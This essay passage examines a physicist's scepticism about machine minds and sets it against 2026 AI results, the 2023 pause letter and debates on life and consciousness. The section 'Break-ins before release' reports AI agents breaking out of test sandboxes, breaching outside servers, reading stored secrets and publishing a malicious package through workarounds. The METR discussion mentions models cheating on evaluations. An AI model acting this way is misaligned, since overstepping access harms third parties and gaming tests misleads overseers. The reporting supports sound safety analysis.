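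Pearl's explanation for the firing squad, that the program could draw on what people had already written, does not cover some AI results from 2026, because nobody had written the answers down. In May, according to *The Decoder*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

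There is similar evidence from longer tasks in software. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer with little or no supervision. METR also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. These figures need to be read with care because they can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. eWeek (2026) reported that the horizon of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 11.3 hours, more than a full working day, if cheating counted as failure. If cheating counted as success, the horizon was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

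Frank could answer that a correct proof doesn't show that the machine reasoned as a mathematician would, and perhaps it didn't. But then "these machines do not reason" is a claim about what goes on inside them, and it gives no grounds for predicting what they will fail to do, as Frank did with his "never". If general intelligence means the ability to solve new and difficult problems across many subjects, the systems of 2026 have made too much progress toward it for "never" to be a safe prediction. He may well be right if it means thinking as people do, but that would be little help in predicting what the machines will be able to do next.

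Some researchers who take AI's abilities seriously still agree with Frank that it differs in kind from human intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in an episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that AI systems learn and reason in ways "really different" from people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI advances towards the human level along a single scale, and expect it to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. On their account, Frank could be right that AI is unlike human intelligence but wrong in his forecast about its limits.

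Confident error is the best current evidence for Frank's view. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October it was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 4 per cent, and these are language models too, so learning by prediction can't by itself explain the high rates.

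The worry about conformity still stands, because it doesn't depend on the machines being weak. People have more reason to arrange their work and habits around a machine that succeeds than around one that fails. The argument requires a gap between what the machines handle well and what people value, and evidence that people are giving up what they value for what the machines handle well. Frank offered examples of the gap and an analogy with social media, but he did not measure the change in people, so the claim remains plausible and untested.

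### Signing a letter with a different demand

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The institute also asked whether people should let machines fill the news with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, and develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

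By 5 May *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had 27,565 signatures. Prominent signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. Olle Häggström, who had strongly criticised Frank's figures on alien civilisations, also signed.

Frank explained his reasons that spring in "I signed the 'pause AI' letter, but not for the reasons you think", also at Big Think. He feared that companies would harm society by rushing products to the public before anyone understood their effects. He had described this pattern in 2018, when he wrote that social media bots had "distorted democracy in dangerous ways" and that nobody could yet foresee the long-term results. So he wanted companies to stop releasing AI systems to the public while research continued. He did not fear that a machine would become conscious and turn on its makers,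 because he denied that there was anyone "in there".

Frank's rule is nearly the reverse of the letter he signed. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) specified that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. A company could have put GPT-4 into every phone in the world and still complied with the letter, as long as it trained nothing stronger. Frank's rule would have allowed it to train a model ten times the size if the model stayed in the laboratory. His version would be easier to monitor, because anyone can see a product launch, while training runs happen out of sight. To monitor training, the institute proposed tracking large pools of computing power and perhaps applying the pause to runs above a set amount of computation.

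The institute said that its staff had written the letter with a few advisers, that the other signatories did not help draft it, and that not all of them agreed with every word. His signature was therefore not dishonest, but it added weight to a demand that was not his own.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, accused some sceptics who signed the letter of inconsistency. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked how people who had just been ridiculing GPT as an unimpressive "stochastic parrot" could now call it a danger to human existence. He added that if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, then GPT-5 ought to be safer, and the laboratories should hurry up and build it. The objection mostly does not apply to Frank, although he had written in February that these machines do not reason and signed within weeks. He did not predict extinction,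 and a system can do damage without great intelligence when companies release it to millions of people. A cleverer model would not cure the harms he feared either, since it might only write more convincing propaganda. Aaronson also reported a reason for signing that is closer to Frank's. A colleague who doubted the stories of AI doom had signed because researchers were still writing papers on the safety problems of ChatGPT when the next model arrived.

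The six months passed without a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) instead cited hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law.

### Break-ins before release

Frank's position rests on the inferences that a machine without consciousness won't pursue harmful ends and that the harm comes with release to the public. Nobody could test either inference properly in 2023, but in 2026 several companies disclosed incidents that bear on both.

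On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks, because the test measured how well they could carry out cyberattacks in isolation. Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to cheat. METR investigated in August and thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded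 four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Anthropic has published a more detailed account of four of its own incidents. In each, a Claude model was told it had no internet access during a hacking exercise, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and tried to use credentials for online payment services. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of those systems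 to enter a real security company's database.

Mythos 5 pursued an end in the sense that matters to the security company. It kept working towards a result, and when one way was blocked it found another. People can describe what it did, and predict that it might do it again, without deciding whether it has experiences. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. If these models lack consciousness, that did not prevent them from taking harmful actions.

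Frank was right, however, that the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and resents its makers is a poor guide to the present danger. Anthropic found no goals in these incidents beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide. One model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, although it continued in most reruns from earlier points. But Frank treated the absence of a self as a reason to look for danger mainly in how people use the machines, and that does not follow. Pearl, who also denied that ChatGPT understood causes, told Mackenzie that a far more capable machine might try out dominating the world and keep at it, and that he did not know how anyone would control it.

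The evidence for the inference about release is weaker. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in the kind of evaluations it runs before releasing a model, and one involved an internal research model. One of the two OpenAI models was unreleased, and the public one did its damage during a test. A halt on releases would not have stopped any of this work, because Frank wanted research to continue and testing is part of research. A lasting ban on training models stronger than GPT-4 would have prevented the incidents, since the models would not exist, but the letter's six-month pause would have ended in 2023. The most direct remedy was to cut the test environments off from the internet as intended, which Anthropic believes would have prevented its incidents.

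Frank's criticism of haste has held up well, although the evidence is somewhat indirect. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this serious, and that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A misconfigured network proves carelessness, which can have causes other than a race for customers. Still, the companies were testing systems whose behaviour they could not predict, which is close to Frank's complaint in 2023. Anthropic now says that safety work must mature faster than capabilities advance, and supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". The pause letter called for something similar three years earlier, and both proposals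 would slow the development that Frank was willing to let continue.

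## Life, experience and the case against machine minds, 2024 to 2026

When Frank denied in 2023 that there was anyone "in there", he relied on a view of the mind that he had only sketched in his NBC essay. He explained it in full in March 2024 in *The Blind Spot*, which he wrote with Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson. The three had tried out the argument in the online magazine *Aeon* five years earlier.

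Frank and Gleiser are the group's physicists, and the book's account of life and cognition follows Thompson's earlier work. Thompson (2012) recalled in *Reply to Commentaries* that he was a research fellow in 1990–91 with Daniel Dennett, a leading defender of the idea that minds are a kind of machine. Thompson took the opposing position in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), written with the biologist Francisco Varela and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They set out the enactive view, which treats cognition as something a living body does to keep itself going.

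The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is an ordinary molecule, and it counts as food only because the bacterium needs it. The bacterium's needs divide its surroundings into good and bad, and enactivists regard its response to that division as the simplest kind of cognition. They think human thought grew out of the same activity. A computer doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, so on this view it lacks the basis for thought.

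### How warmth became a number

Frank, Gleiser and Thompson (2024), in *Book Excerpt*, attack the view that science describes reality as it is apart from any observer. They compare this view to the air, "invisible but all around us". Students absorb it in science classes without anyone defending it. They reply that science is itself "a highly refined, constantly evolving form of human experience" (*The Blind Spot*, Evan Thompson's website).

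One of their examples is temperature, which Thompson also discussed with the philosopher Matthew Segall in *Dialogue with Evan Thompson about "The Blind Spot"* (2024). People begin with the feeling of hot and cold, which is unreliable. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. Early investigators looked for something steadier that changed along with the feeling, such as the height of a liquid in a glass tube. To put numbers on the tube they needed fixed points, like melting ice and boiling water, and they had to choose these before they had a thermometer to check them with. Nineteenth-century physicists then freed the scale from any particular liquid and related the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules:

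$$\left\langle \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 \right\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2} k_B T$$

The left side is the average energy of a molecule of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$, $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero, and $k_B$ is a constant, so no term in the equation represents a person's feeling of warmth.

The authors accept the equation but object to the conclusion that only the moving molecules are real and the warmth is a mere appearance. Physicists reached the molecular description by starting from experience and checking against it at every stage, even if only by reading a scale. The authors think it is a mistake to treat that description as the whole of reality and forget the experience it came from.

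This is a good account of how people came to know about temperature, but it doesn't settle what temperature is. People can use a thermometer to correct their sense of touch, even though thermometers were first meant to imitate it, and the Sun was hot long before anything could feel it. The title of Frank's *Atlantic* essay of March 2024, *The Universe Is Nothing Without Us*, sounds like a denial of this. The more defensible claim is that nobody can do science from outside human life.

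The authors make the same complaint about computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine by thinking about what a person does when working out a sum with pencil and paper, and he left out everything else about the person. A theorist who then claims that people are such machines treats what Turing left out as if it had never been there. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that Turing left out anything thinking needs, which would take a separate argument.

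In early 2024, Frank objected to using the word "hallucinate" for chatbots' errors. Mind Matters (2024) quotes his reason: "There is no one in there to know anything about anything."

The philosopher Tom Clark criticised *The Blind Spot* at length. The authors argue that no objective account can explain consciousness, because anyone who gives such an account is already conscious and relies on being so. Clark disputes this in *Review of The Blind Spot, Part 2* and thinks science may yet explain consciousness in terms that don't presuppose it. He seems to be right that the authors' argument falls short. Biologists rely on being alive, and they still explain how living things work. The authors could answer that consciousness is different because scientists observe everything else through it. That would explain why consciousness is hard to study, but it wouldn't show that explaining it is impossible.

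Segall (2024), in *Review of "The Blind Spot"*, called the book urgent and its argument cogent. But in *More Reflections on "The Blind Spot"* (2024), he worried that the book's emphasis on how badly life fits into physics and chemistry would encourage people to treat life and matter as two separate kinds of thing. Frank's case about AI depends on drawing some such line, so it matters where and how he draws it.

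### What a forager needs to know

Frank's research group has worked on a measure that could help to draw it. Standard information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, measures how closely two things are correlated, but not whether the correlation matters to anyone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed measuring only the information that a system needs to keep existing. To find it, one scrambles some of the information the system has about its surroundings, runs everything again, and sees how much its chance of survival falls. If that chance doesn't change, the scrambled information wasn't semantic.

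In one of their examples, food is equally likely to be in any of five places, so an agent that knows the place has $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information. Three of the places are so close that the agent can eat at once wherever among them the food is. It gains nothing by telling those three apart, and the semantic information is only

$$\log_2 5 - \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2 3 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

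In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Frank, Gleiser and Kolchinsky, applied the idea to a more realistic case. They simulated a forager that moves across a flat field at constant speed, burning fuel as it goes. Food appears at random places and decays. When a piece comes within the sensing distance $R$, the forager turns and moves towards it until it is within a shorter distance $r$, where it can eat. The forager dies when its fuel runs out.

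The team added noise to the forager's sensor, at a level $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 0$ the forager always turns the right way, and at $\eta = 1$ it turns in a random direction. In between, its error is spread evenly over a fraction $\eta$ of the full circle, and each sighting gives it $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about the food's direction. The team ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels and recorded how long the forager lived.

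At first the noise made almost no difference. Then, past a certain level, the average lifetime fell steeply. The team called this point the semantic threshold and derived it from geometry. A forager that sets off at a slightly wrong angle still passes close enough to eat, and it starts to miss some of its food only when

$$\eta > \eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R}.$$

If the forager can sense food twice as far away as it can reach, it can be wrong about the food's direction by up to 30 degrees on either side. That range is a sixth of the circle, so the forager needs $\log_2 6$, about 2.6 bits, per sighting. More accuracy saves it only a little walking. The threshold stayed the same when the team changed the forager's speed or its way of searching, including random wandering and the mixture of short and long moves that some animals use.

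The value of information also depends on how much the forager needs it. If there is enough food for the forager's speed, it can live almost indefinitely with a completely random sensor, and the same bits are then worth almost nothing to it. The measure appeals to enactivists because it treats information as meaningful to the forager because the forager can die. If someone scrambled everything a chatbot had stored about Paris, the computer would keep running as before, so by this measure the chatbot has no semantic information about Paris, however well it answers questions about the city.

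But a historian's knowledge of Roman coins may have no effect on how long the historian lives, and then it isn't semantic information either. Much of what people call thinking is like this. The measure also doesn't separate organisms from machines. Sowinski and colleagues name robots alongside organisms as possible agents, and a cleaning robot that has to find its charger would have some semantic information. Their own forager is a computer program. An enactivist can say that somebody wrote its hunger into the code, whereas a cell's need comes from the cell itself. That may be the difference that matters, but the number of bits doesn't reflect it. The team noted that a hurricane and a cell both feed on a flow of energy but only the cell is considered an agent, and that future work might explain why.

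### Particles, cells and Hans Jonas

Frank took his case about life to a wider audience in December 2025, in the *Atlantic* essay "The Truth Physics Can No Longer Ignore". He argued that living things organise themselves and act on their own behalf, and that physicists will not understand them until they give up a "just the particles, ma'am" attitude. He wrote that, given a simple cell from the early Earth, he could never have predicted that it would evolve into a kangaroo, which he described as "a giant rabbit that can punch you in the face".

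Several readers online thought this was unfair to physics. One with a physics doctorate pointed out that thermodynamics works by not tracking individual particles, and that research on systems far from equilibrium has made a lot of progress in the past 25 years. Another said that climate scientists model the Earth as a system because building it up from atoms would be absurd. The same reader thought a good enough simulation would in principle produce the whole range of possible futures, including some with kangaroos.

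Frank's own career supports the first complaint, since neither AstroBEAR nor his climate models track individual particles. His real target is the philosophical claim that nothing exists beyond particles, which physicists don't need to believe to do their work. The kangaroo example doesn't refute that claim. Unpredictability isn't unique to living things, since nobody could have predicted the course of the Mississippi from the early Earth either.

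In 2026, Frank tried a more ambitious argument in *Why organisms are more than machines*, drawing on Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. Jonas imagined a God who knows the position and speed of every atom and can calculate all their future movements. He asked whether this God could tell a living body from a fresh corpse. An organism constantly replaces its atoms while its pattern of activity lasts, and Jonas thought no list of atoms at one moment could contain that pattern. He also thought that even a bacterium has some feeling of being alive, and a purpose, because it has to keep working to avoid falling apart.

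This doesn't succeed as an argument about recognising life. The God in the story knows every moment, so it could watch a cell take in sugar and rebuild its membrane. Even at a single moment, the atoms in a living body differ from those in a corpse, for example in how much oxygen the blood holds. The God might still not know what it feels like to be the organism, but then the argument is about consciousness, and appealing to metabolism has not made consciousness any easier to explain.

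Frank also cited the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described an organism as a closed loop in which each process depends on others inside the loop. Rosen claimed to show that no computer could fully simulate such a system. If true, this would be a real obstacle for machines, and the only mathematical one in the essay. Other theorists have disputed it. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed a loop of Rosen's kind in a standard formal language for programs, though they acknowledged that life might involve more than the loop.

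From this Frank concluded that predictions of imminent superintelligence or sentient AI "run headlong into" Jonas's analysis. He also mentioned "basic technical grounds" for doubting superintelligence but did not give them. His philosophical ground is that living things are the only systems that indisputably show intelligence. In 2026 that premise depends mostly on the word "indisputably". It is false if settling open problems in mathematics, as machines have done, counts as intelligence, and circular if that work is excluded because a machine did it.

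Frank returned to the subject on Rochester public radio on 5 October 2026. *Coming up* (Dawson, Mack and Williams, 2026) announced an interview with an astrobiologist who "doubts AI's capacity to think", in which he would explain why he considers most conversations about AI misguided and what people should focus on instead. By contrast, the television appearances that the University of Rochester lists for him from January to June 2026 were about Moon missions, meteors, an asteroid and the Pentagon's UFO files.

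### Does a mind have to be alive?

Frank usually speaks of thinking, feeling and being alive together. Other writers separate them, including Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who shares much of Frank's outlook and won the Berggruen essay prize the year after him. Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, published in *Noema* in January 2026, describes intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means" and consciousness as a matter of what it is like to be something. Seth thinks AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, but he doubts that they are conscious.

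Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, divides consciousness further into two kinds, following the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. Access consciousness means that information is available to many parts of a system at once, and it can be described completely from the outside. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly need neither kind, and that where they do need consciousness, they need access consciousness, which current AI models can have. He leaves open whether the models feel anything. If he is right, Frank could be correct that nobody is "in there" but wrong that the machines don't think.

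Frank's main opponents are functionalists, who hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of the job it does in the whole system, so anything with the right organisation can have one, whatever it is made of. Frank is closer to this view than he may seem. He wrote in the Jonas essay that life depends on organisation and not on "specific bits of matter", and a functionalist could say the same about minds. But Frank thinks the organisation must produce and maintain itself, while many functionalists think computation is enough. Some go further and treat life as computation, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas does in Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. He starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a machine able to build copies of itself, and to evolve without limit, must contain a general-purpose computer.

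David Chalmers defends functionalism with a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and it would be strange if their experience faded without their noticing or being able to mention it. Chalmers concludes that silicon can probably support consciousness. Seth replies that exact replacement is impossible. Some neurons, for instance, seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, and silicon parts produce no such waste.

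This argument isn't decisive, because a silicon part could calculate when the waste would have built up and fire at that moment, sending the neighbouring neurons the same signal. Seth's stronger argument is that a simulation usually lacks the powers of what it simulates. For example, a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A simulated calculator is an exception, because it really does add. If thinking is like adding, a computer that simulates thinking is thinking, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that this is true of at least some thinking. Nobody knows whether simulating feeling would also produce it.

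Seth has a positive reason for choosing rain. He thinks that what people perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its signals, and that the most basic guesses are about the body's own condition, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen. The brain makes these guesses to keep the body alive, and they feel good or bad depending on how well that is going. The need to stay alive extends down to the chemistry of single cells, and an algorithm has no such chemistry. An algorithm also doesn't depend on timing, since it remains the same computation even if a million years pass between two steps. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument, that his is a minority view, and that he may be wrong, so his essay is a better guide than Frank's to how much the evidence supports.

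William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, started from biology but reached a different conclusion. In *A New Form Of Life*, published in the same magazine that September, Haseltine (2026) argues that a thing is alive if it reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and takes energy from its surroundings, and that AI does all four. He answers the objection that AI can't survive without data centres by pointing out that a virus can't reproduce without a cell and that people can't live without the Earth's atmosphere.

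The reply is good, because dependence doesn't rule out life. But a virus makes the cell copy it, while AI companies choose to copy their models and design most of the variation too. Haseltine's tests may also count too many things as alive. Recipes could pass, since people copy them, alter them and keep the ones they like, using energy throughout. An enactivist would ask instead whether the system makes and repairs its own parts. By that standard, neither a language model, which doesn't build its own chips, nor a virus is alive.

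So Haseltine and Seth could agree on every fact about data centres and still disagree about whether AI is alive, because they mean different things by "alive". Haseltine's definition doesn't require a nervous system or pain, so if AI meets it, that doesn't show whether AI feels anything. Seth thinks life is probably necessary for consciousness, but he doesn't think it is always enough.

Some people who share Frank's dissatisfaction with reductionism draw the line elsewhere. Sara Walker, who worked with him on planetary intelligence and wrote *AI Is Life*, regards technology as a form of life. McCormick's *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* describes how researchers in the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University briefly disturbed the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells without changing its genes. The worm grew a second head in place of a tail, and when they cut off both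 heads, it grew two again. Frank would have little trouble with the idea that cells pursue goals that aren't obvious from a list of their atoms, but Levin goes further and looks for minds in simple computer algorithms as well.
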